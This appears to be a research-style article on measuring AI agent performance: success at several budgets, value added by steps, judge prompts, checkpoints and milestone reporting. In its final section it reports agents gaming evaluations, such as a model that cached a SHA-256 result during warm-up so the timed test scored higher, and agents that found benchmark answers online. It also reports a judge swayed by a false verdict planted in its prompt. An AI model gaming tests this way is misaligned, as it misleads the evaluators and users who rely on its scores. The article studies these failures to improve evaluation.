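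If the agent can retry, its chance of success also depends on how many attempts its budget allows and whether it keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a test in which Phuong and colleagues' agents failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. When the pass rate p is small at every milestone, the probability of completing the task in B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ in the first case and (Bp)⁴/24 in the second.

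A coding agent usually keeps its files after a failed attempt, so the smaller number is more relevant for it. Both numbers depend on the assumption that the agent does no better from states it reaches by itself than from states the evaluator prepared. The test can't check this assumption.

### Why a high estimate before a failure doesn't prove a mistake

Good step-by-step estimates of the chance of success should often reach 67% at some point in runs that eventually fail. An estimate that high in a failed run is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent squandered its chance.

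Suppose an estimate starts at p, is always correct given what has happened so far, and moves in small steps. Let r be the share of runs in which it ever reaches some higher level a. Every successful run passes through a on its way to 100%. Of the runs that reach a, a share a succeed, because the estimate is correct there. The successes therefore make up ra of all runs, which must equal p, so r = p/a. The runs that reach a and then fail make up r(1 − a), and dividing by the share of all runs that fail, 1 − p, gives

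P(reached a, given failure) = p(1 − a) / (a(1 − p))

When p = 1/2 and a = 2/3, half of the failed runs had a two-thirds chance of success at some point. Out of 1,000 runs, 750 reach that chance, and of these 500 succeed and 250 fail. The 250 runs that never reach it also fail. If a task starts with an 80% chance of success, we would expect 44% of failed runs to have reached 90% at some point.

*A Paradox of Blown Leads* (Pipping and Wyner, 2025) reports nearly the same figure for football. In 10,000 simulated games between equal teams, half of the losers had reached a win probability of at least 66%. In 645 real NFL games between closely matched teams, half had reached at least 67%. The Philadelphia Eagles lost the 2023 Super Bowl after their win probability peaked at 78.4%. By the formula, 27.6% of losers in an even game get that high, which is more than the 21.6% suggested by subtracting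 the peak from 100%.

An agent's chance of success often moves in large jumps. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) proves that in such cases the formula gives only an upper limit on the share of failed runs that reach a given chance. The always-searching agent starts at 87.5%, and each search either finishes the task or lowers its chance, so none of its failed runs reaches 90%, although the formula would allow up to 78% of them to.

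An evaluator can also use that limit to test a series of estimates, since too many high peaks before failures indicate overconfidence. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner checked the win probabilities that ESPN published from 2018 to 2024. They found no clear problem in 1,848 NFL games, but too many extreme peaks in 8,276 NBA games. When an NBA team first reached 95% or more, ESPN gave it a 4.2% chance of losing on average, but such teams lost 6.5% of the time.

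Evaluators can run the same check on agents. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses a predictor that stops a run as soon as it puts the probability of success or failure above 90%. If its estimates were correct, at least 90% of those early verdicts would be right. The share that were right was 90% on BFCLv3, a set of tool-use tasks, but only 84% on τ²-bench. The predictor seems to have been somewhat overconfident on τ²-bench, though sampling error could account for part of the gap.

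Even perfect estimates wouldn't show that a failed run contains a mistake. Its chance of success starts at p and ends at 0, so there has to be a largest drop. When the always-searching agent fails, the largest drop is 50 points, on its third search, even though searching was its best move. In the coding environment used by Shen and colleagues, commands mostly have the same effect every time, so a drop in their curves means that the agent's action was worse than its usual choice at that point. That action still may not have been a mistake. If the agent opens one of four equally likely files and the bug is in another, its chance can fall even though it had no evidence favoring the right file.

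## Should a judge be asked whether a step helped or whether the task will succeed?

Running hundreds of continuations for every failed run takes too much compute for routine use. Having a judge read the record of a run and score each step takes far less, but the scores depend on the question and on how much of the run the judge sees. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, the November 2026 study in which Liu and colleagues found that models tend to favor the easier subgoal, compares two questions: whether the task will succeed after the step, and whether the step helped. Asking whether the step helped gave the best results, which seems to contradict the idea of valuing a step by its effect on the chance of success.

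### The models and the tasks

JEV is a *decision model*, which reads a text and a question and returns probabilities or scores instead of writing an answer. The start-up TypeSafe AI released it in September 2026, and its founder described it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). According to *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026), it costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so scoring every step of thousands of runs is affordable.

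The study tested two other decision models: Perplexity's Decider v1.2, trained from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and OpenAI's GPT Decisions, based on GPT-6 Luna. For comparison, it also tested Luna and Qwen with prompts that asked for probabilities. The sixth entry was Qwen with the probabilities taken from the first token of its answer.

In ALFWorld, the household simulation, an agent had up to 30 text commands per task. Some tasks have two independent subgoals, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. Others have subgoals that must be completed in order, such as heating a mug and then putting it on a table. In *WebShop* (2022), a simulated shopping site, the agent had up to 15 actions to find a product, choose options such as size and color, and buy it. It succeeded only if the purchase fully matched the request.

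When JEV chose the actions itself, it completed 70.8% of the tasks with two independent subgoals and 14.7% of those with ordered subgoals. It could identify the required step once the researchers removed the easier subgoal from the goal. A reminder to consider dependencies hardly helped, changing the six models' success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, trace the problem to difficulty predicting what a command will lead to. JEV favored commands that mentioned an object or place named in the task. It was right 99% of the time when such a command was correct and 36% of the time when it wasn't. When a program simulated each command and showed the result beside it, JEV solved 87% of 134 ALFWorld games, up from 31%. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that accurate summaries of the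 situation so far added only about 5 points. The information JEV lacked was mostly about consequences, which a judge reading a finished run can see.

### Two questions and two views

For the success question, the judge estimates the probability that the agent will finish within its remaining steps if it takes this action and then continues as usual. This probability is the action value Q, which depends on both the step budget and the continuation policy. The help question is "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?" Under its prompt, the judge should still count useful progress if the agent later fails, and should not count an unnecessary detour as useful if the agent later succeeds. The prompt doesn't include the number of steps left.

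Liu and colleagues paired each question with two views of the run. In the *prefix* view, the judge was given everything up to the action but not its result. In the *hindsight* view, it was given the whole run, with any explicit success label removed.

They tested the hindsight view on 462 ALFWorld runs. JEV's average scores were:

| Type of action | Success question | Help question |
|---|---|---|
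| Achieves a subgoal (a milestone action) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changes nothing and reveals nothing new | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Within a run, milestone actions scored 0.36 higher than useless ones when the judge was asked whether the step helped, but only 0.05 higher when it was asked whether the task would succeed. The first question produced the larger gap with all six models.

Even so, the help scores were noisy. If a run had five milestone actions, for example, the researchers checked how many were among its five highest-scored actions. Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of milestone actions on this measure, and GPT Decisions missed 50.2%. The test also uses milestones as the standard, as a progress score does, so a judge could do well on it without tracking the chance of success.

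*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) also found, in customer-service runs, that a judge's ability to detect faults depends on both what it sees and what it is asked. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. Many of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the reply couldn't detect them, whatever it was asked. A judge that saw every step flagged these faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct runs when asked to assess the reply, and 100 points more often when asked to check each step.

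The step-checking judge still didn't check everything. In another set of faults, the reply contained an invented promise. The judge always caught one of the four promises, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

### Why knowing the ending spoils the success question

Suppose the agent that always searches has 12 steps, and its first two searches fail but the third succeeds. Its chance of success is 87.5%, 75% and 50% before the three searches, and 100% after the third. The value added by each search is therefore −12.5, −25 and +50 percentage points.

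A judge that knows how a run ended can put the chance of success at 100% at every step if the run succeeded, and would put it at 0% throughout if the run failed. In both cases the estimate never changes, so it doesn't show which searches helped.

The problem comes from the information the judge has, so the result isn't evidence against using success probability as a measure. Measuring the value a step adds requires an estimate made before the ending is known.

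In principle, a judge could ignore the ending and consider many ways the same agent might have continued. JEV's nearly flat scores suggest that it mostly didn't. Asking whether a step helped works better in hindsight because the answer can differ between two steps of the same run. Hindsight credit assignment also uses the ending, but it can still distinguish between steps because it compares how often an action occurs in successful runs with how often it occurs in all runs.

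Seeing the ending may inflate the help scores too. In successful runs that started with the agent holding, for example, an unheated mug at its destination, JEV's average help score for the first action rose from 0.41 in the prefix view to 0.59 in hindsight. The increase may reflect evidence of how the action led to the goal, or JEV may have scored the action higher just because the run ended well. A comparison with failed runs would help separate these explanations.

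### Using the scores to teach

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They started with GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same credit, and added to each step's credit half the difference between its score and the average score in its group of runs. The table shows the share of tasks the trained models completed. The figures for ordered and other tasks are averages across task types, weighted by number of tasks.

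| Question and view | ALFWorld, all | Ordered tasks | Other tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, prefix | 79.0% | 75.0% | 82.9% | 67.7% |
| Help, prefix | 78.3% | 79.9% | 76.8% | 66.6% |
| Success, hindsight | 69.3% | 70.6% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Help, hindsight | 82.9% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 71.4% |

With outcome rewards alone, GRPO reached 72.8% on ALFWorld and 56.8% on WebShop. JEV completed only 42.9% of the same ALFWorld tasks when it acted, so a model can be good at training others on a task it performs poorly itself. JEV's scores cost $22 to $30 per training run.

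In the prefix view, the two questions worked about equally well overall. The success question had its best result there on tasks without ordered subgoals, and at 82.9% it was the best of any combination, against 79.2% for the help question in hindsight. That lead could be chance, since each figure seems to come from one trained model that the researchers tested three times. Still, the prefix results show that the success question does poorly on ALFWorld only in the hindsight view.

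If a judge gives every step in a successful run 1 and every step in a failed run 0, its scores only repeat the outcome reward. That is consistent with the combination's 69.3% on ALFWorld, which is close to GRPO's 72.8%, but not with its 11.5-point lead over GRPO on WebShop.

There are two possible reasons. The researchers hid WebShop's final page because it contained the score, so JEV had to judge whether the purchase was right without seeing that page. They also took the GRPO results from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of every gain over GRPO. Comparisons between the four rows of the table are more reliable.

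Even the prefix version didn't fully test value added, because it used the probability of success rather than the change in it, so the objection that Setlur and colleagues raised in mathematics applies here too. Suppose a perfect judge scores the agent that otherwise always searches. It gives 75% to a patch with 12 steps left, which was a mistake, and 50% to a search with 4 steps left, which was the best move. Liu and colleagues subtracted the group's average score instead of the chance of success before each step, so the patch still scores higher.

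### Can the help question catch a step that costs too much?

One of the ALFWorld runs contains a clear case. The task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, and the agent put the mug away cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. JEV gave these answers to the help question:

| Step | Action | Prefix | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
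| 8 | Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 12 | Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 |

In the prefix view, putting the mug away cold scored higher than putting it away hot. Hindsight lowered the score for the mistake, but that score was still higher than the one for the necessary trip to the microwave. Steps 6 and 7 cancel out, so they only used up two actions.

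With 30 actions available, that hardly matters. If the agent had only 10, it would have 5 left when it reached the cabinet, enough to go to the microwave, open it, heat the mug, return and put the mug away. If it put the mug away cold, it would have 4 left, too few to take it out, heat it and return it. The same step would lower the best possible chance of success from 100% to zero. But in the prefix view, the help question would have the same input with either budget, so the score couldn't reflect the difference.

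In hindsight, the judge would see that the run ended before the task was done, but the prompt's rule about later failure discourages it from marking the step down for that. The rule rightly protects useful steps in failed runs, but it also protects steps that used up the budget.

In the example of the four failing tests, even a judge that follows the prompt perfectly catches the patches only in successful runs, where they did no lasting harm. When a search succeeds, it fixes all four tests, so the judge can see that any earlier patches were unnecessary. When the run fails, the judge has to count each patch as useful because it made a test pass, even though the patches may have kept the agent from succeeding. It also has to count a search that found nothing as useless, even if searching was the best move.

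This could change what an agent learns. Suppose an agent tosses a coin between patching and searching, and the help scores get the study's weight of one half. If each search works half the time, GRPO's outcome score is on average 0.57 higher for a first search than for a first patch, while the help scores are only 0.03 higher for the patch. If each search works 10% of the time, the outcome score is 0.26 higher for the search but the help scores are 0.40 higher for the patch, so training would push the agent toward patching. This calculation assumes the judge gives 1 for a useful step and 0 for any other, and real scores are less extreme.

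The help question can still save budget by lowering the scores of steps that do nothing, even though it doesn't account for how much of the budget real progress uses. On WebShop, models trained with the help question completed 50.7% of tasks within five actions with the hindsight view and 45.4% with the prefix view, compared with 27.7% and 33.7% for models trained with the success question.

### Other ways to word the question

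Some training methods use questions that come closer to asking what a step uses up. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a mobile phone agent trained with a judge that labels each action as necessary, harmless but useless, or off course. Half of a run's score is the share of necessary subgoals reached. The other half is the number of necessary subgoals divided by the number of steps taken, so every extra step lowers the score. But the penalty for an extra step is the same whether the agent has 100 steps to spare or needs every step it has left.

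In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge looked for tool calls that could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. Across 221 runs by two Qwen models, it judged 68.0% of all calls removable. Asking whether a step could be removed would identify the unneeded patches in a successful run, but the question is harder to apply to a failed run, which may have no sound answer to preserve.

All the failed runs analyzed in *My FAULT* (2026) reached a 30-step limit, and some of their steps plainly achieved nothing. The paper notes that labels for wasted steps also don't show whether correcting one of those steps would have changed the result.

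A question that mentions a step's downsides could also lead a judge to find fault where there is none. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with database access confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, yet failed the run because its prompt included a false verdict from a supposed expert. Any new wording therefore needs testing on steps whose benefits outweighed their downsides as well as on steps whose benefits didn't.

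### An experiment that would settle it

Much of the method already exists. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare successful and failed runs and pick a short segment that might explain the difference. They ran eight continuations from before the segment and eight from after it. On a question-answering task with a search tool, the success rate was higher after the segment for 58.5 to 72.4% of the judges' picks, depending on the judge, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen segments.

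In five of six settings, training with this measured credit also worked better than training directly on a judge's verdicts. Judges can therefore help find important steps, but continuations provide better evidence of a step's value. Jung and colleagues took segments only from successful runs and didn't penalize those with negative estimates, so they weren't looking for progress that did harm.

To test whether visible progress can lower the chance of success, a researcher could pick 48 ALFWorld steps that achieve a subgoal, including some that do so too early, and test each under a generous budget and a tight one. Running the agent 100 times from before each step and 100 times from after it, under each budget, would take 48 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 19,200 runs, as many as Liu and colleagues used to train one model. The standard error of each measured change would be at most about 7 percentage points,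 small enough to detect a step that ruins a run.

The judge would then score the same steps with both questions and both views. For the success question, the researcher would subtract the estimated chance of success before the step from the estimate after it. In a third version, the researcher would add the number of steps left to the help question and ask the judge whether the step was worth the resources it used.

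If the help scores stay the same under the tight budget while the measured chance of success falls, the help question can't detect progress that makes success less likely. If scores from the third version fall with the chance of success, the original question lacked information about the budget, and adding it solves the problem. If only scores from the success question in the prefix view fall, evaluators should use that question to find such steps, even if the help question remains better for training.

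Finally, the researcher would train one model with each kind of score and another with GRPO alone, all in the same setup, and test them with limits of 10, 20 and 30 actions. Under ALFWorld's usual limit of 30, a model that puts a mug away without heating it has time to fetch it again, so a teacher that rewards this mistake may noticeably hurt results only when the limit is tighter.

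## What should an evaluation record and report?

Few evaluators will run 19,200 continuations, but they can learn much about harmful progress from ordinary runs if they record the right things. There is no accepted format for these records yet. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for AI evaluation in general are only beginning to emerge.

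The findings so far suggest this procedure:

1. Choose a budget, enforce it and publish it, and state whether the agent knew about it.
2. Whenever a run reaches a milestone, log the steps, tokens, money and time it has used.
3. Save a checkpoint there that someone can restart.
4. Report the success rate at several budgets next to any progress score.
5. For each milestone, report the share of runs that went on to succeed, split by the budget they had left, and name the agent that continued them.

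### Setting the budget

An agent's score can depend on who decides when it stops. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had five models explore three simulated worlds and work out their hidden rules. The worlds were a grid of letters with secret effects, a machine that transforms strings of letters, and a laboratory for breeding alien organisms. Some models submitted answers too early and others too late, so the researchers tested each model both with fixed steps, where it had to take 50 steps on the grid or with the letter machine and 25 in the laboratory, and with free steps, where it could submit at any point.

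When it could choose how many steps to take, Qwen3-235B cut its tool calls on the letter machine from 99 to 25 on average and scored 6.44 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points on the grid and in the laboratory. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed limits had been too tight for Gemini. But Gemini made fewer tool calls when it could choose (33 instead of 69 in the laboratory), so it may have gained by stopping sooner. All five models did poorly. The best averaged 14.33 points, compared with 26.52 for human players.

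Evaluators also need to define what counts as a step. In this study, actions in the simulated world counted, but taking notes and running calculations did not. Evaluations also differ in how they enforce the limit. In *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for chip-design agents, the harness checks the budget between calls, so one long call can overshoot it. An agent that is over budget at the next check has to stop, and the grader scores whatever it has produced. The log should therefore record both the nominal limit and what each run used.

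Money is the budget that most users care about. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. For each benchmark, they plot accuracy against cost and mark the best accuracy available at each price. On one web benchmark, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and one built on GPT-5 cost $171. The cheaper agent was also slightly more accurate, at 42% against 40%, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Spending more on reasoning didn't reliably help either, since a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

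Dollar figures go out of date quickly. The price of o3, for example, has fallen by 80% since its release, so evaluators should publish token counts too. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard's data in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* and found a run listed at $489.29 whose tokens cost $41.76. The discrepancy came from the accounting for cached input, which providers usually sell at a discount. Logs should therefore list ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes and output separately.

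### Success at several budgets

A success rate at a single budget can hide how close an agent is to being useful. In the four-tests example, the agent that patches first never succeeds in 12 steps. With one more step, it would have time for a search after its three patches, giving it a 50% chance of success. The table compares it with the agent that always searches, using the original 50% success rate per search. The score is the average share of tests that pass at the end.

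| Step limit | Always searches: success | Always searches: score | Patches first: success | Patches first: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 75% | 0.75 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 87.5% | 0.875 | 0% | 0.75 |
| 13 | 87.5% | 0.875 | 50% | 0.875 |
| 16 | 93.75% | 0.94 | 50% | 0.875 |

At 13 steps the two agents have the same average score, but one succeeds 87.5% of the time and the other 50%.

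An evaluator can sometimes measure success at several budgets from one set of runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests cybersecurity agents, caps each run at one cost and then counts how many runs had succeeded at every lower cost. The agents don't know the cap, so a lower one wouldn't have changed how they acted. But an agent that knows its budget might search when it has 12 steps and settle for a patch when it has 3, so the evaluator has to run each budget separately.

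Some researchers reduce the whole curve to one number. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) uses the average height of the curve up to a token budget B:

area = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ F(c) dc

Here F(c) is the best score so far after c tokens. For the agent that always searches, with steps as the budget and success as the score, the area up to 12 steps is (4×0 + 4×0.5 + 4×0.75)/12, or 0.42. That number is useful for ranking, but a user limited to four steps needs to know that the agent's success rate at that point is 50%.

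The curve doesn't have to rise, because real agents don't always use extra budget well. When Luo and colleagues gave the model GLM-4.5 between 25 and 150 steps, with 32 runs at each limit, it did best in the breeding laboratory with 25. They think the longer record of experiments overwhelmed the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a similar result for estimating redshifts, an astronomy task where a perfect score is 1 and always guessing the average earns 0. Without background information, agents fell from −0.43 with a short budget to −0.71 with a long one, but with a description of the interface they improved from −0.61 to −0.38.

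A run that ends at its limit hasn't necessarily failed because of the limit. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), national AI safety institutes tested two unnamed models on hacking exercises. One model often hit its token limit, but raising the limit didn't raise its success rate. Failed runs typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones, so an average cost per run combines two very different figures. Reporting them separately lets users see what a failure will cost.

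### Checkpoints that someone can restart

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that saving work during long runs is practical. The researchers ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks in machine learning, systems programming and related areas, with 2 to 12 hours per run. In each task, the agent tries to improve a correct but mediocre solution, and a grading program scores the result from 0 to 1. Agents were told to keep a journal and commit their work to version control after every round, so the researchers could also score the intermediate versions. The 756 runs and follow-up experiments cost about $100,000.

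One of those follow-ups shows why a checkpoint should save more than files. From a point near the middle of a run, the researchers let the agent continue normally and also restarted it with the same code but without its memory, notes or code comments. When the agent continued normally, its next version scored 0.145 higher for LongCat-2.0 and 0.036 higher for Claude Opus 4.7, but 0.013 lower for Kimi K2.7 Code. An evaluator who restores only the files will therefore usually underestimate the chance of success, and by more for some models than for others.

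### Success after each milestone

If the log records the budget left at each milestone, the report can show how reaching that milestone affected the chance of success. The table shows this for the agent that chooses between patching and searching by coin toss. It assumes 320 runs of 12 steps, with outcomes in exactly their expected proportions, so every count is a whole number. Each run is counted in every row it passes through, and the last column gives the chance of success if the agent that always searches took over at that point.

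| Tests passing | Progress score | Steps left on arrival | Runs | Later succeeded | Success, coin-tosser continues | Success, always searches from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 320 | 185 | 57.8% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 9 | 160 | 70 | 43.8% | 75% |
| 1 | 25% | 5 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 6 | 80 | 20 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
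| 3 | 75% | 3 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the evaluator left out the steps column, the success rates after one, two and three passing tests would be 38%, 17% and 0%. Those rates would be enough to show that patches are a bad sign, but they would hide the difference between a run that passes one test with 9 steps left and one that does so with 1 step left.

An evaluator can fill in the first six columns from a good log, without extra runs. But in a real benchmark, runs that reach a milestone late may mostly be runs of harder tasks. To separate the effect of lateness from that of task difficulty, an evaluator can compare runs of the same task, or restart a few late runs from their checkpoints with more budget to see whether they recover.

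*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) already reports most of what such a table needs. In its main task, a security agent has to find a value generated by the environment, carry out 2, 8 or 20 further actions, and then use the value to get the final result. The task is meant to test whether the agent can still use the value later, and a run can test this only if the agent finds the value first. The paper therefore reports how many runs succeeded, how many found the value, and how many of the runs that found it went on to succeed. The value counts as found only if it appears in the run's record, so trying to find it isn't enough.

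Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only 6 of 15 runs and succeeded in 5 of those 6, so its overall score of 5 out of 15 is weak evidence of poor memory. The agent kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others over the web. A follow-up experiment tested this explanation on 92 newly generated versions of the task. In each version, one run received a hint about which services used which protocol, and another received an equally long message with no useful content. The hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%.

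The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash behaved differently on the same versions, finding the value in 98.9% of runs with the useless message and 79.1% with the hint. With the useless message, it succeeded in 44.0% of runs and the older model in 64.4%, so a progress score based on finding the value would rank the two models in the wrong order. Across all conditions, 97.6% of the older model's runs that found the value succeeded, compared with 36.1% of the newer model's. The study doesn't establish why. Each run had at most 90 commands, and breaking down the 36.1% success rate by how many commands remained when the model found the value would show whether it was running out.

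An estimate of success often depends heavily on which agent continues, but that doesn't make it arbitrary, because the real outcome depends on this too. A user who will run Gemini 3.7 Flash needs the 36.1%, and the 97.6% would mislead them. Reporting the chance under a second policy as well shows how much a handover would gain. In the table, the coin-tosser has a 43.8% chance after its first patch and would have a 75% chance if the agent that always searches took over, a gain of 31 points. Evaluators can also use a fixed reference agent to compare states reached by different agents, as long as its version stays the same.

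### Matching the measure to the purpose

Someone choosing an agent to deploy should look at its cost and its final success at the budget it will have. Partial credit can mislead them, as it would with the two Gemini models or the agent that patches first.

Developers need more than the success rate to know what to fix, because agents with similar results can have different weaknesses. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.652. They tied at 0.555 on solution framing, which measures how high an agent's best score climbs and how early. GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution, which measures whether an agent's changes run and give correct results (0.958 against 0.889). Gemini scored higher on feedback control, which measures how well an agent keeps good results and recovers from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858).

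Even these diagnostic scores need to be read alongside the number of scored rounds. Gemini averaged 2.5 per run, compared with 10.1 for GPT-5.5, so it had fewer opportunities to make its work worse. When it did, it recovered less well. Intermediate scores can also show a loss that isn't visible in the final score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 80.4% of its best score to the end of a run, compared with 98.1% for Opus 4.7. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's developer could recover some of that loss by having the agent restore its best version before finishing.

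Value added is a better measure of a single decision than final success or partial credit, which are of little use because a failed run may contain good decisions and a successful one may contain pointless patches. Ideally, the evaluation would also compare the decision with another action the agent could have taken.

Value added is a bad way to rank agents because it averages zero over many runs when measured under an agent's own policy, however good the agent is. It can also mislead someone looking for weaknesses, since the largest drop in a run may be due to bad luck.

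### The cost of continuations

Measuring value added with continuations is expensive. In the study by Li and colleagues, a run by Opus 4.7 cost $89.90 on average. If a continuation from halfway costs half as much, running 100 from before a step and 100 from after it costs about $9,000. That is too much to spend on every step of every run, and most evaluations don't need it. The success curve and most of the milestone table come from ordinary runs, so an evaluator can run continuations only for a few decisions where the table shows a sharp fall.

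Evaluators can also spend less on choosing between agents. Srinivasan and Menzies tested *successive halving*, which gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the worse half and repeats with the rest. On a set of 48 software bugs, it picked a suitable agent 80% of the time for 6.6% of the cost of running every candidate on every task. A suitable agent only had to be affordable and not measurably different in accuracy from the best affordable one. The result also assumes that the evaluator knows each task's cost in advance, and the advantage shrinks otherwise.

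That standard is looser than it sounds. On the same 48 bugs, a run that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 percentage points below the leader, which cost $170.78, and the data weren't enough to distinguish the two. A report should therefore give the number of runs behind every rate, including the rates in a milestone table. The row with 10 runs would be very weak evidence if the data were real.

### What happens when developers optimize the score

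Once an evaluator publishes a score, developers will train agents to raise it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is safe. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, such as its chance of success, and J₂(π) its average score on the published measure, or *proxy*. The proxy is *unhackable* on a set of policies if the set contains no two policies π and π′ for which

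J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching to a policy with a higher score never lowers the true reward.

When a search works half the time, the agent with 12 steps could follow any of four plans. Always searching succeeds 87.5% of the time, with an average score of 0.875. One patch followed by searches gives 75% and 0.8125, two patches and a search give 50% and 0.75, and three patches give 0% and 0.75. If these are the only plans available, partial credit is unhackable, because no plan has a higher average score than another but a lower success rate.

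That changes once the agent can choose between plans at random. Suppose it searches at every step in 10% of runs and makes three patches in the other 90%. Its average score is 0.7625, and it succeeds 8.75% of the time. It scores higher than the plan of two patches and a search, which succeeds 50% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally the case when the set of policies is rich enough that every action probability can vary a little. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same value. This result is relevant to language-model agents because they sample their actions and training adjusts the probabilities gradually. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified.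 The definition is strict, though, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking in practice.

One version of a value score passes the test: the evaluator adds up the changes in V over a run, using the actual result, 1 or 0, as the final value. The intermediate estimates cancel, as they do for potential-based bonuses, leaving the result minus V at the start. If every agent on a task starts with the same V, the totals rank agents exactly as their success rates do, even if the intermediate estimates were wrong. The total is therefore safe to publish, but it adds no information beyond the success rate.

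Scores that don't cancel are riskier, because a developer could raise the average estimate during a run, the number of steps with positive value added or a judge's ratings without making the agent succeed more often. If the continuations are run in a simulation, the evaluation could also rank policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if a simulation differs from reality enough to change the ranking of any policies, it will almost unavoidably reverse the order of some pair on large sets of policies.

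The final tests are also a proxy for the goal. Li and colleagues describe a task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a digital fingerprint of data. Its program computed the fingerprint during the warm-up, then returned the stored answer during the timed run. The score rose by 0.620, although the function was no faster. Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs with a language model and found eight cases in which an agent had come across a benchmark's answers online. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones, and compare agents on hidden tests that developers haven't been able to train against.
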